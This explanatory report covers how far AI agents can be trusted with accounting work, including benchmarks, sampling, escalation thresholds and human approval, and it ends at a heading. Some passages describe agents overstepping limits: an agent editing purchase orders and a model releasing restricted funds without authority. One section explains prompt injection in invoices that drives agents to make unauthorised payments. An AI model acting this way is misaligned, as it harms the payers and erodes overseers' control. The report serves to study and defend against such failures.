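An answer in v2 scores zero if it gets any essential fact or number wrong, and otherwise earns partial credit. If every detail has to be right, the best score falls to 50.88% or 55.79% (Vals publishes both figures). The best agents score above 80% on earnings analysis and on general questions about filings, but the top score for financial modelling is 34.5%. An overall score of 65% could therefore lead a finance director to overestimate or underestimate an agent's reliability, depending on the task.

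A model's general reputation is also a poor guide to how well it does finance work. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, ranks 34th of 81, scoring 53.54% at $6.82 a question, while GLM 5.3 Flash scores 57.85% at 10 cents a question. Vals keeps its main test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and sells access to a separate set of 450.

### Errors carried into the next month

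Most of these tests give the agent a fresh start on every task, but in a real ledger each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. In 2025, Penrose Labs, a New York team of AI researchers, tested agents on this kind of continuous bookkeeping with AccountingBench. The agents had to close the books of a real software company over a year, and Penrose compared their results with those of a certified public accountant. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, but they became less accurate as the year went on.

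The 2025 scores are out of date, but better models can still make this kind of error. For example, the manufacturer might pay $10,000 a month for maintenance, and the agent might record January's bill as new equipment. The agent chooses accounts partly by looking at past invoices, so it would copy its mistake in February and each month after that. By December, ignoring depreciation, the accounts would show $120,000 of equipment that doesn't exist. The agent's monthly accuracy would still be 99.99%, because it got only one of 10,000 invoices wrong each month. The bank reconciliation wouldn't catch the error, because the right amount of cash left the account every time.

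Newer tests largely don't measure this problem. APEX-Accounting freezes each company at one month-end, and FinBalance supplies the opening balances for each set of documents. An agent in either test never has to work from accounts it got wrong earlier.

### Long chains of steps

Errors also accumulate within one task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. For ten steps at 99% each, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

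| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 7.7% |

Errors at different steps are rarely independent. A blurred scan may cause the agent to misread the supplier, the amount and the order number together, which concentrates the errors in fewer invoices. In the manufacturer's case, ten steps at 99% accuracy would spoil about 956 of 10,000 invoices a month if the errors were independent, 100 if every step failed on the same invoices, and 1,000 if no two errors fell on the same invoice. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy per step is therefore compatible with a tenfold range in the number of bad invoices.

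Agents can also work out the right figure, then drop or contradict it before the end. Benchek and colleagues found this in seven of the 74 failures in their study. Testing each step separately would not reveal the problem, because the agent had done the earlier step correctly.

Checks between steps can stop an error from spreading. If software blocks an invoice whose total differs from the order, a misread amount causes a delay instead of a bad entry. But checks can't detect every error. A simple comparison would have passed the law firm's two zeros because they matched.

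### The same task, run again

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so an agent's average success rate doesn't show how consistent it is. An agent that averages 50% might always get the same half of its tasks right, or it might have an even chance on every task. The first kind is easier to manage because the company can learn which tasks not to give it.

Benchek and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task. Muse Spark had the highest share of tasks with at least one fully correct run, at 21.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share with all eight runs fully correct, at 2.6%, or about four tasks. The first figure is what a model might achieve if somebody could always pick out its best answer, but in a finance department that may require redoing much of the reconciliation.

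Even an agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run would succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time. The single-run success rate matters more for an invoice that the agent processes once, but a controller who needs the same reconciliation to be right every month from January to August needs something close to eight successes in a row.

A company can run a task twice and send it to a person if the answers differ. Matching answers are some evidence that the work is correct, but the agent may have made the same mistake both times. Using two different models doesn't fully solve this. On one APEX-Accounting task, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a single new lease as the total for the whole company. To estimate how often this happens in a particular department, a company needs to test the agents on that department's own work.

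### What happened in accounting firms

Benchmarks measure agents on prepared tasks, usually without an accountant's help. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) studied what happens when accountants use generative AI for real clients. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company whose software classifies transactions, records accruals (costs that belong to a month but haven't yet been billed or paid) and reconciles accounts. The company supplied data from 79 small and medium-sized firms, covering hundreds of thousands of transactions. In an outline of the project, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, they say they used the software's staged rollout to study its effects.

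In actual accounting work, accountants who used AI closed the month 7.5 days sooner and had general ledgers that were 12% more detailed, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025). Their weekly client support rose by 55%, and they moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as quality checks and talking to clients. The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research*.

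It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the software caused, because firms that choose to use AI may already be better organised or have clients with tidier records. Introducing the software in stages allows before-and-after comparisons, but the problem remains if the keenest firms go first. Choi and Xie also registered a randomised experiment, which is a better way to separate the software's effect from existing differences between accountants who adopt it and those who don't.

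Neither of the two headline results measures accuracy directly. A team can close its books early with wrong figures. A more detailed ledger might split "office costs" into rent, software and postage, but this helps a reader only if each bill goes to the right account. The results also come from accountants working with AI, so they don't measure how the software would perform alone. According to the trial registration, the intervention ran from November 2024 to March 2025, before any of the models in the 2026 tests existed.

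Senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had marked it as uncertain, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers told CFO Dive readers that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of good suggestions. The same person can therefore trust the software too much on hard cases and too little on easy ones. General concern about errors and inaccuracy, which 62% of accountants in the survey reported, doesn't necessarily prevent this.

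### Documents that mislead an agent

Accuracy tests mostly assume that documents are trustworthy, but some in accounts payable are not. A fraudster may alter the amount or bank details on a genuine invoice, and an agent may read the altered invoice correctly and still pay the wrong amount or the wrong account. A document can also contain text written to influence the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and may treat something in a document as an instruction.

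*SoK*, a survey of agents that handle money, describes how such text can lead to an unauthorised transaction when the agent has access to payment tools. A clerk who reads a strange sentence on an invoice will usually ignore it or ask about it, but an agent with permission to pay might act on it within seconds. The survey deals mainly with cryptocurrency and payments between software systems, and there is strong direct evidence for only some of the attack routes it lists. It gives good reason to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't estimate how often an invoice agent would act on such text.

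FinBalance tests a related skill, noticing when documents contradict each other. Tumpati and colleagues planted a contradiction in 230 of their 710 document sets, such as an invoice whose total didn't add up or an invalid tax-exemption certificate. The correct response was to identify the problem and refuse to produce a balance sheet.

The feedback that had improved the models' balance sheets made smaller models worse at detecting contradictions, with drops of between 13 and 52 points. This may be because a model told that its totals disagree focuses on making them agree, even if the documents themselves are wrong. A company that judged its agent only by completed balance sheets would have counted the change as an improvement.

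Consistency checks won't catch a careful forger who makes the invoice, the covering letter and the new bank details agree. Detecting the forgery requires evidence from outside the documents, such as a call to the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also do the work correctly but take an action that nobody authorised. Suppose the manufacturer's agent finds that an invoice and a purchase order don't match because a buyer typed the wrong quantity. It has access to the purchasing system, so it corrects the order to match the invoice. The final figures are right, but the agent has changed the record that was supposed to be an independent check on the invoice, and next time the error may be in the invoice.

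Most benchmarks would not penalise an agent for reaching a correct answer by an unauthorised route. In APEX-Accounting, the marking model is given the agent's final answer but not the log of how it got there, so such an agent could receive full marks. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require a person's involvement, so it can't reward an agent for stopping to ask permission.

Some agents misjudge who can authorise an action, even when they have the relevant documents. In one APEX-Accounting task, releasing a restricted balance of $15,000 required the donor's written authorisation. Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as that authorisation and released the money, although the director had no power to lift the restriction.

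In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This gives no failure rate for invoice processing, but it shows that a leading developer considered the problem serious enough to hold back a model, and that a newer model isn't necessarily better at staying within limits.

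For a finance department, this makes the agent's permissions at least as important as its instructions. If the manufacturer tells its agent never to edit purchase orders but gives it a login that can edit them, the control depends on the agent following instructions. With a read-only login, the purchasing system rejects any edit. The company should still log any attempts, because an agent that keeps trying to change orders may also be exceeding its authority somewhere the company hasn't blocked.

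## How can a firm match its trust to an agent's record?

A company can test an agent on the company's own work and give it more authority only when the results justify it. The company can first run the agent without letting it act, then compare its output with verified results. After release, it can check samples of the agent's work and widen or withdraw the agent's authority based on what the checks find. At each stage the agent can look safer than it is, because the checks miss some errors or cover too few of the cases that matter.

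### Shadow mode and verified outcomes

In shadow mode, an agent works alongside the existing process, and the company records and compares its output but doesn't use it. The manufacturer's clerks would keep processing all 10,000 invoices a month while the agent processed the same ones with no power to post or pay them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out a 90-day plan for a company's first agent, treats this as the most important discipline. Shadow mode can expose missing data, fragile links between systems, needless escalations, and employees' unrecorded corrections.

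The clerks should decide without seeing the agent's answers, since otherwise they may copy them. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind, with a simple score:

*agreement rate = (all cases − disagreements) / all cases*

If the agreement rate is below the target, the developers rework the system before release. Suppose the manufacturer's agent and clerks disagree on 300 of the 10,000 invoices, for an agreement rate of 97%. The agent's accuracy may differ from this rate. Somebody has to check the 300 invoices against delivery records, supplier statements and bank records, and may find that the clerk was wrong on 120 of them. Invoices on which the agent and the clerk made the same mistake count as agreements, so the manufacturer also needs to check a random sample of agreements.

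People can be a poor standard of correctness. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared language models with people who review law firms' bills. Experienced lawyers did best among the people at deciding whether to approve or dispute an invoice, but their F-score was 0.720, well below the weakest model's. The F-score accounts for both missed problems and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. An agent trained to agree with such reviewers would learn their mistakes too.

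Verifying outcomes also takes time. A duplicate payment may come to light only when the supplier's next statement arrives, so the firm can't yet reliably tell whether the agent handled last week's invoices correctly.

Even a long shadow run can't show whether the agent would copy its own past mistakes, because the clerks are still keeping the ledger it consults. The company can test for this by giving the agent a separate copy of the ledger and letting it close several past months in a row, starting each month from the balances it produced for the month before.

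### How much a clean sample proves

After release, nobody processes every invoice a second time, so the company has to rely on samples. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen invoices and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct invoices in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

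Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean invoices the bound is about 0.3%, so the manufacturer's accounts could still contain 30 errors a month. The bound rises with each error the reviewers find.

| Errors in 1,000 checks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Errors a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 30 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 47 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 78 |
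| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 170 |

A small pilot is weak evidence that an agent is accurate. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong still has a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. Rare errors are hard to rule out even with a large sample. To show that fewer than one invoice in 10,000 leads to a payment to a fraudster, the manufacturer would need to check about 30,000 invoices, its entire volume for three months, and find no such payment. A limit on what the agent can pay is a more practical protection against errors that rare.

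The formula also assumes that reviewers find every error in the sample. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to consider how thorough the search was before interpreting a count of zero. If the manufacturer's reviewers catch only half the errors in a sample of 1,000, finding none is compatible with an error rate of about 0.6%, twice the figure in the table.

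Some invoices will be impossible to check because, for example, the delivery record is missing. A firm could count these as errors when assessing its agent, rather than replace them with easier ones, since missing records and wrong entries may well go together. The audit-sampling standard of the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires auditors to count a selected item as an error if they can't check it by any suitable method.

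The checks must also be independent. If 1,000 invoices come from 20 suppliers and the agent treats each supplier's invoices alike, reviewing them is closer to 20 independent checks than to 1,000. Reviewers should draw invoices from many suppliers and across the whole month. They should include invoices the agent processed without asking for help, because sampling only the cases it escalated would miss the mistakes it made confidently.

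### Large and unusual invoices

Suppose 100 of the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices are for more than $50,000, and together they account for $10 million of the $40 million it pays. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. If all ten are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for large invoices is still about 26%. The company would have good evidence about small invoices but almost none about the large ones, which make up a quarter of what it pays.

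The firm can fix this without doing more work by checking all 100 large invoices and a random 900 of the others. In its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, the UK audit regulator, the FRC, describes the same choice for auditors, who can test everything, pick specific items or take a sample.

An invoice's type matters as much as its value. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's agent got 0.5% of invoices with purchase orders wrong and 10% of those without. If the company checked 500 of each, it would find about 2.5 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, a combined rate of 5.25%. That overstates the agent's error rate, because invoices without purchase orders make up half the sample but only 10% of all invoices. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.45%. The separate rates are more useful than the total for deciding how much authority to give the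 agent.

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows that even a large purchasing record can contain few precedents for a specific situation. The paper analyses 251,734 cases from a multinational company, from order to payment, and counts how often each next step followed each situation. When it defined a situation only by the latest activity, 3.2% of the steps had fewer than 1,000 precedents. The share rose to 12.5% when it added the type of item, the value, the invoice-checking rule and whether a person or a system had acted. The next step was hardest to predict after a changed approval or a cancelled delivery. A company might therefore have 1.6 million recorded events and still know little about how to handle a changed approval on an expensive order.

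### Confidence scores and escalation

Sampling measures an agent's average reliability, but a company also has to decide which individual invoices a person should check. It can have the agent, or separate software, give each result a confidence score, and then send any result that scores below a threshold to a person.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so about 90% of invoices scored at 90% should be correct. An agent that is right on 98.6% of invoices could score every one at 98.6% and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell which ones to check. To be useful, scores also have to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

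#### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes 145 errors in 10,000 invoices. At a low threshold it might escalate 500 invoices containing 80 of the errors, and at a high threshold 2,000 invoices containing 130. If each invoice takes five minutes to review, the high threshold adds 125 hours of review and finds 50 more errors, or one for every two and a half extra hours. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on what an error costs.

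DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold for a calibrated agent. If the agent acts with probability *p* of being right, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Escalating costs one review. The agent should therefore escalate when

*p < 1 − (cost of review / cost of error)*

If a review costs $5 and a wrong posting costs $100 to correct, the threshold is 95%. If the error is a $4,000 payment that the company can't recover, the threshold is nearly 99.9%. Postings and payments therefore need different thresholds. It would also take thousands of verified payments to show that an agent is right 99.9% of the time when its score is 99.9%, which is a good reason to send payments to a person whatever the score.

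The formula holds only if the reviewer always gets the right answer. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, escalation prevents half as much loss, and the threshold for the $100 posting falls to 90%. Poor review therefore makes fewer escalations worthwhile, and it leaves the company with more errors whether or not it escalates less.

Pal and Bhattacharya measured the trade-off between human involvement and errors with a simple simulated agent that took whichever step had been most common in the past. It escalated to a person when precedents were few, the next step was hard to predict or the value was high. With a strict setting, it needed a person about three times per case and finished 55.6% of cases without a wrong step of its own. With a looser setting, it needed a person 1.9 times per case and finished 45.2% without one. A step counted as wrong if it differed from what the company's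 staff or systems did, which may itself have been a mistake. An agent built on a language model might do better.

#### Can agents judge their own work?

Studies from 2026 mostly find that an agent's stated confidence is a bad basis for escalation. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three leading models of the time to estimate whether finished solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so they were no more useful for deciding which to reject.

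Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve this. Before the work began, the three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. These were hard programming tasks, and the figures for invoices would be different.

Errors in reading financial documents follow a similar pattern. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two models on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The models' own confidence distinguished correct readings from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74. Asking the same model five times and counting matching answers worked no better, because the model often gave the same wrong value every time.

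The OCBC team built a separate score from outside evidence: whether the print was legible, whether the value was where that field normally appears, whether it passed simple rules, and whether a second model read the same value. This raised the AUROC to more than 0.9. The table shows the share of fields the method could accept without review while keeping their error rate under a chosen limit.

| Documents | Limit of 5% | Limit of 10% | Limit of 20% |
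|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

With the models' own confidence and a limit of 10%, the figure was never above 7%. The improvement is large, but 10% is a very loose limit for accounts payable. Even at 5%, an invoice with six accepted fields would be entirely right only about 74% of the time if the errors were independent. At that limit, nearly three-quarters of the fields on real invoices would still go to a person. The score is also weakest on unfamiliar layouts. The authors expect these to be rare in a bank and to go to human review, but a forged invoice might also have a new layout.

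*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a more impressive result from Perfios, a financial-software company. Using Kumar's combined score, software accepted 80% of invoice fields with 99.1% accuracy. The test set had only 267 fields, so this means about two errors in 214 accepted fields. By the method above, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, more than three times the observed rate.

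Training can also improve an agent's estimates of its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a study from the business-software company SAP, rewarded a small model when its confidence at each step matched whether it eventually finished the task. On tasks in a simulated household, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent became good at recognising tasks it would fail, but was much worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. An invoice agent trained this way might recognise that split deliveries are difficult but be unable to identify which ones it had matched wrongly.

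A company can escalate doubtful cases to a stronger model first and send a person only those that remain doubtful. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this arrangement with models that grade other models' answers. On one benchmark, the stronger model repeated 15 of the first model's 75 errors, so escalating to it could not have corrected those. A company can easily copy the procedure for setting the escalation threshold, which is to choose it using verified examples from the work the system will do and to escalate everything if no threshold meets the target.

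### Widening an agent's authority

In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose moving an agent through four stages: assisting, sharing the work, supervised autonomy, and autonomy under human-set policy. They argue that people should reduce oversight only after measurable improvement. They don't say how much improvement is enough, so a company has to choose its own test.

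The manufacturer could decide to tolerate a 0.5% error rate on postings for domestic invoices with purchase orders. The agent would pass with 600 clean checks, or with no more than one error in 1,000. Two errors in 1,000 would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.63%, and the agent would get no more autonomy. If the agent passed, the manufacturer might raise the value limit from $1,000 to $5,000 but keep the rules for foreign invoices and payments the same. Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause if errors increase.

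The company should fix the sample size and pass mark before it sees any results. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 5% chance of getting through 600 checks without an error. If its sponsor repeats the test every month, though, the chance of passing at least once in a year is about 46%.

Proposed limits for finance work differ, especially on payments. MGI Research's *How Should Enterprises Think About Finance AI Safety and Governance?* suggests fully automating exposures under $1,000 per transaction, letting a person override the agent between $1,000 and $25,000, and requiring approval beforehand above that. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment as a use to avoid and invoice exception reports as suitable for a pilot. Neither reports a test of its limits.

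MGI's limits apply only if other conditions, such as cheap reversal, also hold, and MGI tells firms to add up the cost of repeated errors. If the manufacturer's agent made 5,000 payments a month of $500 each and got 1% wrong, every payment would be under the limit, but the errors would total $25,000 a month. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) likewise treats access to payments and the right to take irreversible actions as conditions that good scores elsewhere can't offset. This approach seems better here, because a record of accurate postings gives no evidence of what happens when the agent can send money.

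### Taking authority back

An error such as paying an account that nobody approved, or editing a record the agent had no right to change, should end the agent's authority at once, without waiting for the monthly figures. Suspending the agent after every ordinary error in coding transactions would make it useless, so for those the company needs an error limit that allows for chance variation.

Suppose the agent's normal error rate is 0.3% and the manufacturer checks 1,000 invoices a month. It should expect to find three errors a month on average. A rule that suspends the agent at five errors would do so in about 18% of months even if the error rate had not changed. A limit of eight would cause a false alarm in only about 1% of months, and would still have a 78% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 1% in the first month. The manufacturer could investigate at five errors and suspend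 the agent at eight.

A company can suspend an agent from a single class of action. An agent that has started to choose the wrong accounts, for example, might lose the right to post but continue to read invoices and draft entries. The company should also check the agent's earlier work for the same mistake, because the monthly sample contains only a tenth of the invoices and could have missed earlier cases.

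A model change calls for a new test even if the old model made no errors. DiSorbo and Ju found that models from the same family can differ greatly in when they ask for help. GPT-5 mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5 nano escalated that often when its accuracy was 91%. Replacing nano with mini could sharply reduce the number of cases that reach a person, and a manager might mistake this for better performance. The study covered tasks such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, not invoices, but it gives a strong reason to measure escalation again after any switch.

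Instructions can change this behaviour. When DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5 mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and gave it more time to reason, it made the correct escalation decision 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A new prompt can therefore change an agent's record as much as a new model can.

A firm can prepare for model changes by keeping a few hundred verified past cases, including difficult ones, and running every new version on them. Each new version then needs its own period in shadow mode and fresh data for its confidence thresholds. Because the record starts over with each version, frequent changes limit how much evidence can build up. If the manufacturer checks 250 invoices a month, it will have 3,000 after a year, enough to put an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate if all are clean. If the vendor changes the model every three months, the manufacturer can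 check only 750 invoices per version, and the bound cannot fall below 0.4%.

Withdrawal also requires people who can take over. If the manufacturer has reassigned the two people it would need to check every invoice, it will be under pressure to keep using an agent it no longer trusts.

### What changes people's trust

Good measurements don't help if the people using the agent ignore them. Vendors often recommend explanations to build trust. *Designing trustworthy AI*, from the financial AI developer Kensho, advises showing the agent's reasoning step by step and linking to its sources, but reports no test of whether this helps people find errors. Reviewers can at least check the linked sources, whereas an explanation may just make a wrong answer more persuasive.

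Experiments outside finance support that concern. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Seeing an explanation made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right.

Showing people the model's confidence has worked somewhat better. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Seeing the model's confidence helped them rely on it more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Confidence scores can only help if they are accurate, and the cheque-reading tests in *CARLAR Influence* (2026) show how they could mislead. GPT-4.1's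 average confidence in the amount written in figures was 94.9 on cases affected by one type of hallucination, compared with 83.7 overall, while Claude's was lower on such cases than overall. A reviewer who learned to rely on one model's high scores could be badly wrong about the other's.

How much accountants heed software's warnings of uncertainty seems to depend on experience. In Choi and Xie's research, junior staff heeded them less than senior staff did. The study was observational, so it doesn't show whether more training would make junior staff behave like senior staff. BNY coached reviewers who rejected correct payments, but Microsoft's account gives no before-and-after figures to show whether the coaching worked.

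Seeing an error can also lower trust too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before they chose between its forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. A finance team that hears only about the agent's worst mistake may react the same way, so its manager should report the agent's error rate beside the clerks' rate on the same kind of invoice.

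## Does human approval catch an agent's errors?

People who approve an agent's actions catch some of its errors, but often fewer than their employer would expect. In one large test, paid software testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous actions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for accountants who approve an agent's invoices, so a finance department has to measure its own. It can then decide which actions need human approval and which it can control better another way.

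### Why companies rely on approval

Many commercial agents ask for approval before they act. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that four of five popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did so at least some of the time. Approval also fits the way finance departments already work, since a manager who used to approve a clerk's invoices can approve the agent's instead.

In anti-money-laundering work, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) favours having the system gather and cite the evidence while investigators remain accountable for the outcome. In a study for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS), 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could produce errors or reach wrong decisions, and ICAS (2026) stressed the importance of human oversight.

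Having an agent prepare invoices instead of a clerk changes the approver's job more than it changes the process, because the manager may now be the first person to look at each invoice rather than the second.

### Supervising a system that is usually right

The classic argument against relying on human approval comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for failures. As *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarises it, the system usually works, so the person gets little practice at the task and loses track of what the system is doing. A clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for a year then has to judge the split delivery that the agent got wrong. Audit firms seem aware of the problem. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found them preparing for it by controlling how staff use AI tools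 and training auditors early in their careers.

Later research describes two related habits. Complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right, and automation bias is giving its output too much weight and discounting evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, for example, the agent fails to flag a duplicate invoice and the reviewer doesn't look for one. In an error of commission, the agent might report that a delivery matches the order, and the reviewer approves it although the warehouse log shows otherwise.

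Errors of omission can be very common. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3% of the same events. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites the review as showing that people are especially likely to skip verification when they have a lot else to think about. Most finance teams are in that position at month-end.

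Checking less can also be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on each item. In his model, *q* is the agent's error rate and *κ* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Checking is worth the time only if *q* is above a break-even rate, *q†*:

*q† = κ / (extra minutes that a missed error costs)*

*best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†)*

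Suppose an approver needs two minutes on average to find an error, and a wrong payment takes 2,000 minutes longer to fix if it goes out than if it is stopped at review. The break-even error rate, below which checking takes more time than it saves, is then 0.1%. If the manufacturer's agent gets 1.45% of payments wrong, the approver should spend about 5.3 minutes on each payment, and about ten wrong payments in 10,000 will still go out. If the approver thinks the agent's error rate is a tenth of what it is, they will spend about 45 seconds on each, and about 100 will go out. If a missed error takes only 100 extra minutes to fix, as it might for a posting, the break-even rate is 2%. The agent's error rate is below that, so under this model checking isn't worth the time.

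In this model, a more accurate agent saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of wrong payments until its error rate falls below 0.1%. Careful approval is also hard to sustain, because checking 10,000 payments a month at 5.3 minutes each would take about 890 hours, or more than five full-time staff. The model also assumes that reviewers search as well at the end of the day as at the start, which experiments contradict.

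### What experiments have found

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of human approval in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, which traditionally asked the user before it ran a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to use it in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

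Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing approval with that automated check. The testers also weren't risking their own code. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without, and the evidence was weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. A treasurer who is responsible for the money would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to a treasurer, who also gets tired.

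*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, found much less deference. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI system's estimate. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Under time pressure, they didn't follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

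Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw a pupil's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The page showed which answers were right, so the teachers only had to count. When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' corrected marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if the label named a colleague, and by 22% more if it named an AI system. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no clear difference. If accountants behave the same way, they may be slow to question an agent that wrongly rejects an invoice, because its strictness looks competent.

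Research on auditors is mixed. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on auditors who discount good AI-based advice because it threatens their confidence in their own skills. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports another experiment, in which believing that an analysis tool was sophisticated could bias auditors' judgement. That effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had been overlooking signs of misstatement. Holmstrom and Peters's *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* proposes two experiments that would test generative AI directly.

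Some evidence suggests that errors get past review in practice. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports a survey in which 26% of respondents said AI errors had reached their board or an outside audience. The figure doesn't show how many errors reviewers caught.

### How approval changes with experience

The most detailed 2026 data come from programmers who review code written by AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. They divided each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order.

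| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of the agents' code rose while approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. The researchers think habit explains the rise better than justified trust does, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' proposals, which is far from reflexive approval, where people approve by habit without a check that could lead them to refuse.

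Other users have stopped approving individual steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer but interrupt it more often. A summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, says that use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced, while interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. These users may be watching the agent instead of approving its steps. Watching works if a person has time to step in, but an agent could send a payment in seconds.

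A long run of approvals is a poor reason to give an agent more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than because their trust has grown.

### What an approval log can show

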